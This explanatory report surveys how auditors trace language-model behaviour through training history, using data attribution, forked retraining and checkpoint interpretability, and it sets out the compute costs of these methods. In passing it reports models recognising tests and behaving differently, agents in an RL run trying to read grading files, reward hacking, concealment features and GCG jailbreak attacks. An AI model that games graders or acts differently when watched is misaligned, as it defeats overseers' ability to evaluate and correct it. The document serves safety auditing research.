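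In a real audit, Anthropic used an early checkpoint to trace a fault to the training data. Some early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, and before the prompt gave any plausible reason to do so. When the researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some SFT examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and found such examples in the data.

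This is the closest known case of an audit finding a cause through the training history. The researchers used the content of the descriptions to find the data, and they needed only one checkpoint, so the finding didn't depend on when anything emerged. No published audit decision appears to have depended on when a feature emerged.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution is a more direct way to look for causes. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most common methods use an example's gradient, which is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. If a coding exercise and a harmful answer would push the weights in similar directions, training on the exercise probably makes the harmful answer more likely.

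In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this on emergent misalignment. They took the 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matched secure ones from the original experiment and compared each example's gradient with the gradients of harmful answers from a misaligned model. To make the method fast, they compressed the gradients and used only those from the network's last four blocks. The AUROC below measures how well this similarity separates the insecure examples from the secure ones.

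| Model that supplies the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUROC before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

After fine-tuning, the method worked well in Mistral and only slightly better than chance in Qwen. It also transferred badly in one direction. With gradients from Qwen and answers from Mistral, it usually ranked the secure examples as more harmful than the insecure ones. So an auditor can't assume that one model's gradients will explain another model's behaviour.

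In the column for the original models, the scores are close to chance or below it, so the method could not have identified the dangerous examples before fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link emerges only after a model has become misaligned. Two checkpoints can't show that, because the link could have formed before the first harmful answer. Repeating the measurement at checkpoints during fine-tuning would show which came first.

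The method worked better on the simpler problem of finding ordinary-looking examples that weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers scored all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 post-training dataset by their similarity to known unsafe answers and removed the highest-scoring 20%. They trained three small models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to each harmful request.

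| Success rate of GCG attacks | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| 20% removed by a language model judging the text | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| 20% removed by gradient similarity | 37% | 30% | 41% |

All the gradients came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters that had not been through this fine-tuning, so here they did transfer to other models. The researchers retrained the models, so the result is also evidence that the removed group as a whole caused the effect, but it does not show which examples in it mattered. Removing more data did not help. With 40% removed, the success rate for the Llama model rose back to 39%.

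Attribution is therefore often more useful than a date for answering "which data caused this?" But it needs the training data, which few outside auditors have, and it can also need the training history. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) points out that standard influence methods treat an example's effect as fixed, although the same example can help a model early in training and hurt it later. For example, data that helps a model learn "dog" could later make it harder for the model to tell a poodle from a terrier.

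An older method called TracIn, which Barez and colleagues describe, allows for this by adding up the similarities over saved checkpoints:

influence ≈ Σₜ (gradient of the training example at checkpoint t) · (gradient of the test example at checkpoint t)

Suppose a training example's contributions at three checkpoints are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4. Its total influence is 0.2, so it helped overall, but an auditor with only the last checkpoint would conclude that it did harm. The separate contributions also show when the example mattered most. The test quantity could be the activity of a concealment feature instead of an answer, which would connect the feature to particular examples and to a time in training.

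### Changing one thing at a time

Knowing when a feature or circuit emerged isn't enough to establish its cause, because developers usually change several things between stages, often including the learning rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the safety of Olmo 3 models from different stages and branches, and cautions that the branches differ in both data and objectives. Differences in their safety therefore can't be attributed to reasoning training alone.

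The best way to separate such causes is a branched retraining experiment, which Barez and colleagues call a forked run. Researchers go back to a checkpoint from before the change, continue training from it several times, and vary one factor at a time. Suppose a feature's average activity rose from 0.10 to 0.60 during a stage that introduced both new RL tasks and a higher learning rate. Four branches might give these results (invented data):

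| | Old learning rate | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Old tasks** | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **New tasks** | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The feature needed both the new tasks and the new learning rate. Going back to the old tasks would lower its activity by 0.48, and going back to the old learning rate would lower it by 0.45. These effects add up to 0.93, almost twice the whole rise of 0.50, so it makes no sense to ask what share each factor caused. A comparison of checkpoints from before and after the stage would show only that the activity rose from 0.10 to 0.60, and an auditor would probably attribute the rise to the new tasks.

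Researchers should also run each branch with several random seeds, because a single pair of early branches could differ by chance. In research that Barez and colleagues cite, branches that started early in training and differed only in random noise could reach quite different solutions, while branches that started later tended to reach similar ones.

Intervening on how a structure forms can give even stronger evidence. The researchers who identified when the induction circuit forms also changed the architecture so that the circuit could form within one layer instead of two. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned it sooner. This showed that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop, whereas removing the circuit from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it. There is no equivalent experiment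 yet for refusal, deception or evaluation awareness.

### Features that disappear

An auditor can't find a feature in a finished model if training has removed it. Hoffend's concealment features appeared and disappeared between training stages. Barez and colleagues describe small models that learned to use examples in their context, then lost this ability while their loss was still falling. Comparing only the start and end of training would miss these changes.

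A feature missing from the finished model could still do harm if it has not really gone or has left something behind. One of Hoffend's features faded and later came back, so an absence at one checkpoint may be temporary. Early events can also have lasting effects. In one study of neural networks that Barez and colleagues cite, poor-quality data caused permanent deficits when it was used early in training, but not when it was used later.

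This evidence concerns abilities and small networks. Nobody has shown that a deception feature that disappeared during training made the finished model less safe, and no known audit decision has depended on such a feature. For now, the argument strongly supports saving intermediate checkpoints but only weakly supports searching all of them.

### Similar models with different pasts

Two features, or two whole models, can look the same at the end of training and still differ in ways that their histories explain. For example, Stecher and colleagues found that long-lived features mattered more than comparable shorter-lived ones, at least in the larger model. Removing features one at a time showed no difference, even between broad and narrow ones. The effects appeared only when the researchers removed whole groups, and they needed the training history to group features by lifespan.

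Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, found something similar in whole models. They made two versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave one version safety training on 1,000 examples, and trained the other on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Both ended with attack success rates close to zero.

The researchers then trained both versions on the same harmful examples. The version with the harmful training history became unsafe faster at all three sizes. An auditor who tested only refusals would have judged the two versions equally safe.

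The models also differed internally before this last step. Yang and colleagues used a Jacobian Lens to list the 20 words that each activation most promoted, and a language model counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. For example, "phishing" appeared in a list from a model that was refusing to help with deception. The versions previously trained on harmful content had more such words on average, but the gap was small. The largest, in the 4B model, was 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. These versions had also received twice as much training, so the harmful content may not explain the whole difference.

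The study shows that training history matters, but it also supports auditing finished models. The researchers measured the difference in finished models, and they recommend this approach partly because an auditor may not have the earlier data. An auditor who can measure a model's vulnerability directly has less need to know the model's training history. Neither study reports an audit in which knowing a feature's or a model's past changed a decision.

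### Testing a less suspicious version

If a finished model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, an earlier checkpoint that recognises them less often may give more reliable results. Of the five arguments, this one has come closest to affecting a real audit. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often, which helped Anthropic conclude that some of the later improvement was genuine. The company did not say that its release decision depended on this evidence.

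The main objection to using an earlier checkpoint as evidence about the final model is that it is a different model. Later training may have fixed problems the checkpoint had or introduced new ones. An earlier checkpoint is therefore better for finding possible problems to look for in the final model than for ruling them out.

A model that mentions tests less often may still be just as aware of them. Researchers could check this with an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully. If that holds, researchers could use one NLA on several checkpoints and compare how aware each is of tests without saying so.

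Researchers can also reduce awareness in the final model. The same team had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. On all eleven, the NLA detected awareness as often as before or less often, though some of the differences were within noise. When this works, it is usually the better option because it tests the model people will use.

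### Time to change course

Finding a problem during training is useful if a warning comes before the behaviour and acting on it works better than repairing the finished model. There is some evidence that acting early can work better. Barez and colleagues describe how Deep Ignorance filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, and fine-tuning could not easily bring it out. By contrast, removing knowledge after training may only suppress it.

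But that project chose its filter before training and didn't need warning signs from the model's internals. Persona vectors can likewise flag harmful fine-tuning data before a run begins. As developers get better at screening data in advance, fewer problems remain for monitoring to catch during the run.

Barez and colleagues propose that developers choose a measure, set an acceptable range for it in advance, and monitor it at each checkpoint. If the measure left that range, developers would change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint, then test the model again. Researchers have demonstrated the separate steps, but no published system runs the whole loop at scale.

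False alarms could make such a loop impractical. In one study in the same survey, statistics such as policy drift and the diversity of the model's outputs predicted future reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82. A warning with that score might catch about 75% of the bad steps while also flagging 25% of the good ones. If 5% of steps were bad, only about one alarm in seven would be correct. That may be acceptable if the response to an alarm is to read some transcripts, but not if it is to discard days of training.

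Developers can also find some problems during a run without looking inside the model. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), researchers audited an RL run every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time across 147 training environments. They searched the logs for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the files used for grading, and confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. They based these decisions during training on the model's behavior rather than its features. To justify monitoring features as well, researchers would need to use both methods on the same training run and show that feature monitoring detects problems earlier or finds problems that log audits miss.

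## What does it cost to examine many checkpoints?

Searching a training history requires researchers to run the model at each checkpoint to collect activations, train dictionaries on them, store the data, and work out what the resulting features mean and do. Simple formulas can estimate the compute and storage needed to within about a factor of ten. For a mid-sized open model, both are tiny compared with what pretraining requires, and researchers usually run out of time before they run out of either.

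### The formulas

Researchers count computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token and about 6N to train on it, because working out the updates takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Suppose a study covers C checkpoints and L layers of width d, with T tokens per checkpoint and F features per dictionary. Then:

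pretraining on D tokens ≈ 6ND FLOP

collecting activations ≈ 2NTC FLOP

training dictionaries ≈ 12dFTCL FLOP

storing activations ≈ 2dTCL bytes

An SAE has about 2dF weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder, so training it takes 12dF FLOP per token. The storage formula assumes two bytes per number. The formula for collecting activations doesn't include L because one run of the model produces activations at every layer. A researcher who needs only a middle layer can stop each run there and save about half the compute for this step.

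A crosscoder takes as much computing to train as C separate SAEs of the same size. The difference is that all its parameters have to be in memory at once:

crosscoder memory ≈ 16 × 2dFC bytes

The 16 bytes hold each weight, its gradient and two running averages that the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps for it, at four bytes each.

The remaining costs depend on how many features someone examines:

labelling ≈ features × checkpoints × time per feature

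causal tests ≈ 2N × features × checkpoints × prompts × tokens per prompt

### A worked estimate

For example, a researcher might examine 32 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model whose training on 4 trillion tokens required about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The researcher would use 400 million tokens per checkpoint and study one layer of width 4,096 with dictionaries of 65,536 features. The figures below are estimates from the formulas.

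Collecting the activations takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training 32 separate SAEs takes about 4 × 10¹⁹. Together that is 0.13% of the compute used for pretraining. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a reasonable rate for an NVIDIA A100, would need about 610 hours, so eight of them would finish in just over three days.

The activations take up about 105 TB. A crosscoder for all 32 checkpoints has about 17 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it describes. It needs about 275 GB of memory, which is more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold.

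The next table changes one choice at a time.

| Change | Collecting (FLOP) | Training SAEs (FLOP) | Share of pretraining | Stored activations | Crosscoder memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.13% | 105 TB | 275 GB |
| 32 layers | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.89% | 3,400 TB | 275 GB per layer |
| 16 times as many features | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.50% | 105 TB | 4.4 TB |
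| 10 times as many tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.3% | 1,050 TB | 275 GB |
| 154 checkpoints | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.63% | 505 TB | 1.3 TB |

With small dictionaries at one layer, running the model is the larger cost. With many layers or features, training the dictionaries is.

Collecting activations takes TC/3D as much compute as pretraining, where T is the number of tokens collected per checkpoint, C is the number of checkpoints, and D is the number of pretraining tokens. This ratio depends on how long the model trained but not on its size. Pythia-6.9B was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, so collecting 800 million tokens at each of 32 checkpoints, as Ge and colleagues did, would take about 2.8% of its pretraining compute if every run went through the whole model.

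### Do reported figures agree?

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on models with about a billion parameters, using 400 million tokens. They took the dictionary size from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs released in 2024 for Google's Gemma 2 models. On one A100, a crosscoder took about 6 hours for two checkpoints and closer to 12 for three. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the formulas give 5.3 and 8 hours, including the time to run the models. The study covered nine pairs and three triplets of checkpoints with three random seeds each, for a total of about 270 GPU-hours.

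The formula for training dictionaries is less accurate for the crosscoders that He and colleagues fitted to the readout. It predicts about two GPU-hours for Pythia-6.9B, but each of their fits, across 32 checkpoints of a model with about 7 billion parameters, took 16 to 32. The gap probably comes partly from their use of slower 32-bit arithmetic and partly from moving data between four GPUs. A cautious budget would therefore allow several times the estimate. The memory formula gives 137 GB for this crosscoder, which is consistent with their report that the fit works on four 40 GB GPUs.

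Their method also needs only the checkpoints' weights, so it avoids collecting and storing activations. But it describes how the model scores its next word and can't find a harm or deception feature in the middle layers.

The formulas also match the linear growth in memory and computation that Ge and colleagues reported. To fit their crosscoder in memory, they divided the snapshots among several processes. Each process encodes and decodes only its own snapshots, so it reads only their activations from disk. The processes add up their encoding results to get the shared feature activities. This division spreads the memory and computation over more machines without reducing the total.

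The SAE that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, 32 times as many as in the worked example. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's width, but at a width of 4,096 that SAE would have about as many parameters as the example's 32-checkpoint crosscoder. At that width, a crosscoder with 2.1 million features and 32 checkpoints would need almost 9 TB of memory. With this many features, it is much more practical to train one SAE and apply it to several snapshots, as Wang and colleagues did with snapshots from before and after fine-tuning.

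### Keep the weights and discard the activations

In the worked example, one checkpoint's activations take up 3.3 TB, but its weights take up only 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. It is therefore usually better to store the weights, regenerate the activations when needed and delete them after use. This is easy with separate SAEs. Training a crosscoder requires every checkpoint's activations on the same token at the same time, so the researcher must either load all 32 models at once (about 450 GB) or store the activations in batches.

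A developer could keep 1,000 checkpoints of this model in 14 TB. A branched retraining experiment restarts training from a checkpoint, so it also requires the optimizer's running averages. Together with the full-precision weights, these take up about 84 GB per checkpoint. Saving them often is still cheap compared with repeating the training, which is the only way to recover an unsaved checkpoint.

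### Cheaper plans

The following estimates are for the same 7-billion-parameter model, but with all 154 checkpoints available, as in Pythia.

| Plan | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Probes at all 154, on 2,000 prompts of 100 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0003% |
| Crosscoder on 3 chosen checkpoints | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.012% |
| One SAE, applied to all 154 on 10 million tokens each | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.018% |
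| Bisection, with a new SAE at each of 8 checkpoints | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.033% |
| Warm-started SAEs at all 154 | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.035% |
| New SAEs at all 154 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.63% |

Downloading the checkpoints takes longer than running probes on them. The probing takes little more than an hour on one GPU, while downloading 2.2 TB of weights at one gigabit per second takes almost five hours. Once the activations are on disk, fitting a new probe at each checkpoint takes almost no extra compute, so compute is no reason to use only a frozen probe, which can fail just because a feature's direction has changed. However, probes can only find features that researchers have thought to look for.

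Applying one SAE to every checkpoint can reveal unexpected features, at least in the checkpoints whose activations it still reconstructs well. Most of the compute goes to running the 154 checkpoints, so using fewer tokens would reduce it.

Warm starts save the most training tokens when used for a full series of SAEs. Xu and colleagues' schedule for 57 checkpoints of Pythia-410M uses 1.1 billion tokens in all, compared with 17.1 billion if every SAE had started from scratch. The estimate in the table assumes a similar saving, with 20 million tokens for each later SAE. That estimate may be too low if the checkpoints are widely spaced, since each SAE then has more to relearn.

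In the table, training a warm-started SAE at every checkpoint takes about as much compute as training eight SAEs from scratch. The warm-started SAEs can also be trained while the model is still training, since each needs only the current checkpoint and the previous SAE. A crosscoder can't be trained until all its checkpoints exist. Warm starts are therefore better for monitoring a run in progress, provided someone checks that the features keep their meanings.

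With crosscoders, most of the saving comes from using few checkpoints. Some evidence suggests that the skipped checkpoints can be approximated afterwards. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M's readout, then averaged its weights for neighbouring checkpoints to describe eight others it wasn't fitted to. The averaged weights explained almost as much of the variance at those eight as the crosscoder did at the original 32. But all eight came from step 10,000 or later, after the fastest changes, so early in training it is safer to examine the checkpoints themselves. The method was also less accurate around a late disturbance in Pythia-1B, and it hasn't been shown to work for activations.

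### Bisection

For a lasting feature, a researcher can keep testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining range, as described earlier. Suppose the feature first appears at step 30,000 in a model with Pythia's checkpoints. The tests might go like this:

| Test | Step | Feature present? | Onset lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66,000 | Yes | by 66,000 |
| 2 | 28,000 | No | after 28,000, by 66,000 |
| 3 | 47,000 | Yes | after 28,000, by 47,000 |
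| 4 | 37,000 | Yes | after 28,000, by 37,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | Yes | after 28,000, by 32,000 |
| 6 | 30,000 | Yes | after 28,000, by 30,000 |
| 7 | 29,000 | No | after 29,000, by 30,000 |

A binary search through 154 checkpoints takes at most eight tests. Doubling the number of checkpoints adds only one test, so a search through the roughly 1,450 checkpoints that Xu and colleagues count for the first OLMo models would take at most 11.

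Besides missing transient features, bisection is sensitive to errors. If each test is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight are right only 66% of the time. An error in the last tests moves the estimated date by a checkpoint or two, but an error in the first test sends the search into the wrong half of training. Running every test three times and taking the majority raises the chance of eight right answers to 94%, but triples the number of tests. Repeating only the early tests and any whose result is close to the cut-off would require fewer runs.

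Bisection suits a single property. If a researcher wants to date 100 features that emerged at different times, the searches will together visit many of the checkpoints, and a full series of warm-started SAEs becomes the better choice. Bisection is also unnecessary with probes, since testing all 154 checkpoints takes little compute. It is most useful for tests that take a lot of compute, such as training several dictionaries at a checkpoint or steering with many features.

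### When checking costs more than computing

Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour, a researcher costs $60 an hour, and the researcher takes five minutes to read a feature's top examples at one checkpoint and decide what the feature responds to. The 610 GPU-hours in the worked example then cost about $1,200, the same as 20 hours of the researcher's time, or about 240 readings. Following eight features through all 32 checkpoints takes 256 readings, so it would cost slightly more than the GPU time.

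A person would need about 5,500 hours to read all 65,536 features at a single checkpoint. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by hand limits how far their method can scale, and they used a sample of 256 features for their statistics on how features change. A language model can label far more. Ge and colleagues had one rate features from ten text samples each. At an assumed 1,500 tokens per feature, a whole dictionary would take about 100 million tokens. But someone still has to check some of the labels, and separate dictionaries at 32 checkpoints contain 2.1 million features in total. A crosscoder needs only one set of labels for all the checkpoints, which can save more than any reduction in its computation.

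Causal tests can also take more compute than collecting the activations. Ablating each of the 65,536 features separately, on 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens at 32 checkpoints, would take about 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over three times as much. Integrated gradients estimate all the effects together and, with ten points per prompt, would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than the separate ablations.

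The estimates seem good enough to decide which features to ablate. Bayazit and colleagues checked theirs by ablating the ten most important features one at a time and comparing each ablation's effect at two checkpoints. On three kinds of sentence in Pythia and OLMo, the rank correlation between the estimated and measured shifts ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. For relative decoder norms, which take even less compute, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.98, so decoder norms alone are an unreliable way to choose features for a causal test. The check covered only features that the estimates had already ranked highly, so it provides little evidence about whether the estimates missed other important features.

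The work of steering is harder to reduce, because someone has to judge the model's answers. Wang and colleagues had to steer with 1,000 candidate features to find their final ten. Generating one answer per feature to each of their 44 test prompts gives 44,000 answers, and repeating this at 32 checkpoints would give 1.4 million. If an automatic grader flagged 1% of them and a person spent half a minute reading each flagged answer, the reading would take almost 120 hours. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength for each of the strongest features to keep the answers coherent, and the right strength could well differ between checkpoints.

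For a much larger model, computing again becomes a larger share of the work. Collecting activations from a model with 100 times as many parameters takes 100 times as much compute, but a person doesn't need more time to read an example.

### How to spend a fixed budget

For a known property such as refusal, a sensible order of work is to use the cheapest test everywhere and the most expensive ones only where it finds a change:

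1. Choose the prompts and cut-offs, then measure the behaviour and fit both kinds of probe at every checkpoint. Run the same probes on the untrained model for comparison.
2. Pick about five checkpoints around the largest changes, including at least one from before the probe onset.
3. Train a crosscoder on those checkpoints, then train it again with two other random seeds on the same activations.
4. Use gradients to choose about 100 features, ablate them directly, and have a person read the 20 that matter most at all five checkpoints.
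5. Use bisection to narrow the ablation onset, repeating the tests that decide the date.

For the model in the worked example, the three crosscoders would take about 130 GPU-hours and the reading about eight hours. The extra seeds add relatively little compute, because collecting activations takes more than four times as much as training one crosscoder on them. If money runs short, it would be better to drop a checkpoint than a seed or the ablations, since an approximate date backed by a causal test is more useful than a precise date for a feature that may have no effect.

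This order doesn't work if the auditor doesn't know what to look for, because there are no labelled examples for the probes. The auditor should instead apply one SAE to all the checkpoints, measure its reconstruction error at each, and train new dictionaries where the error is high. More of the budget should then go to reading and steering, because most of the features that change will be unrelated to safety.
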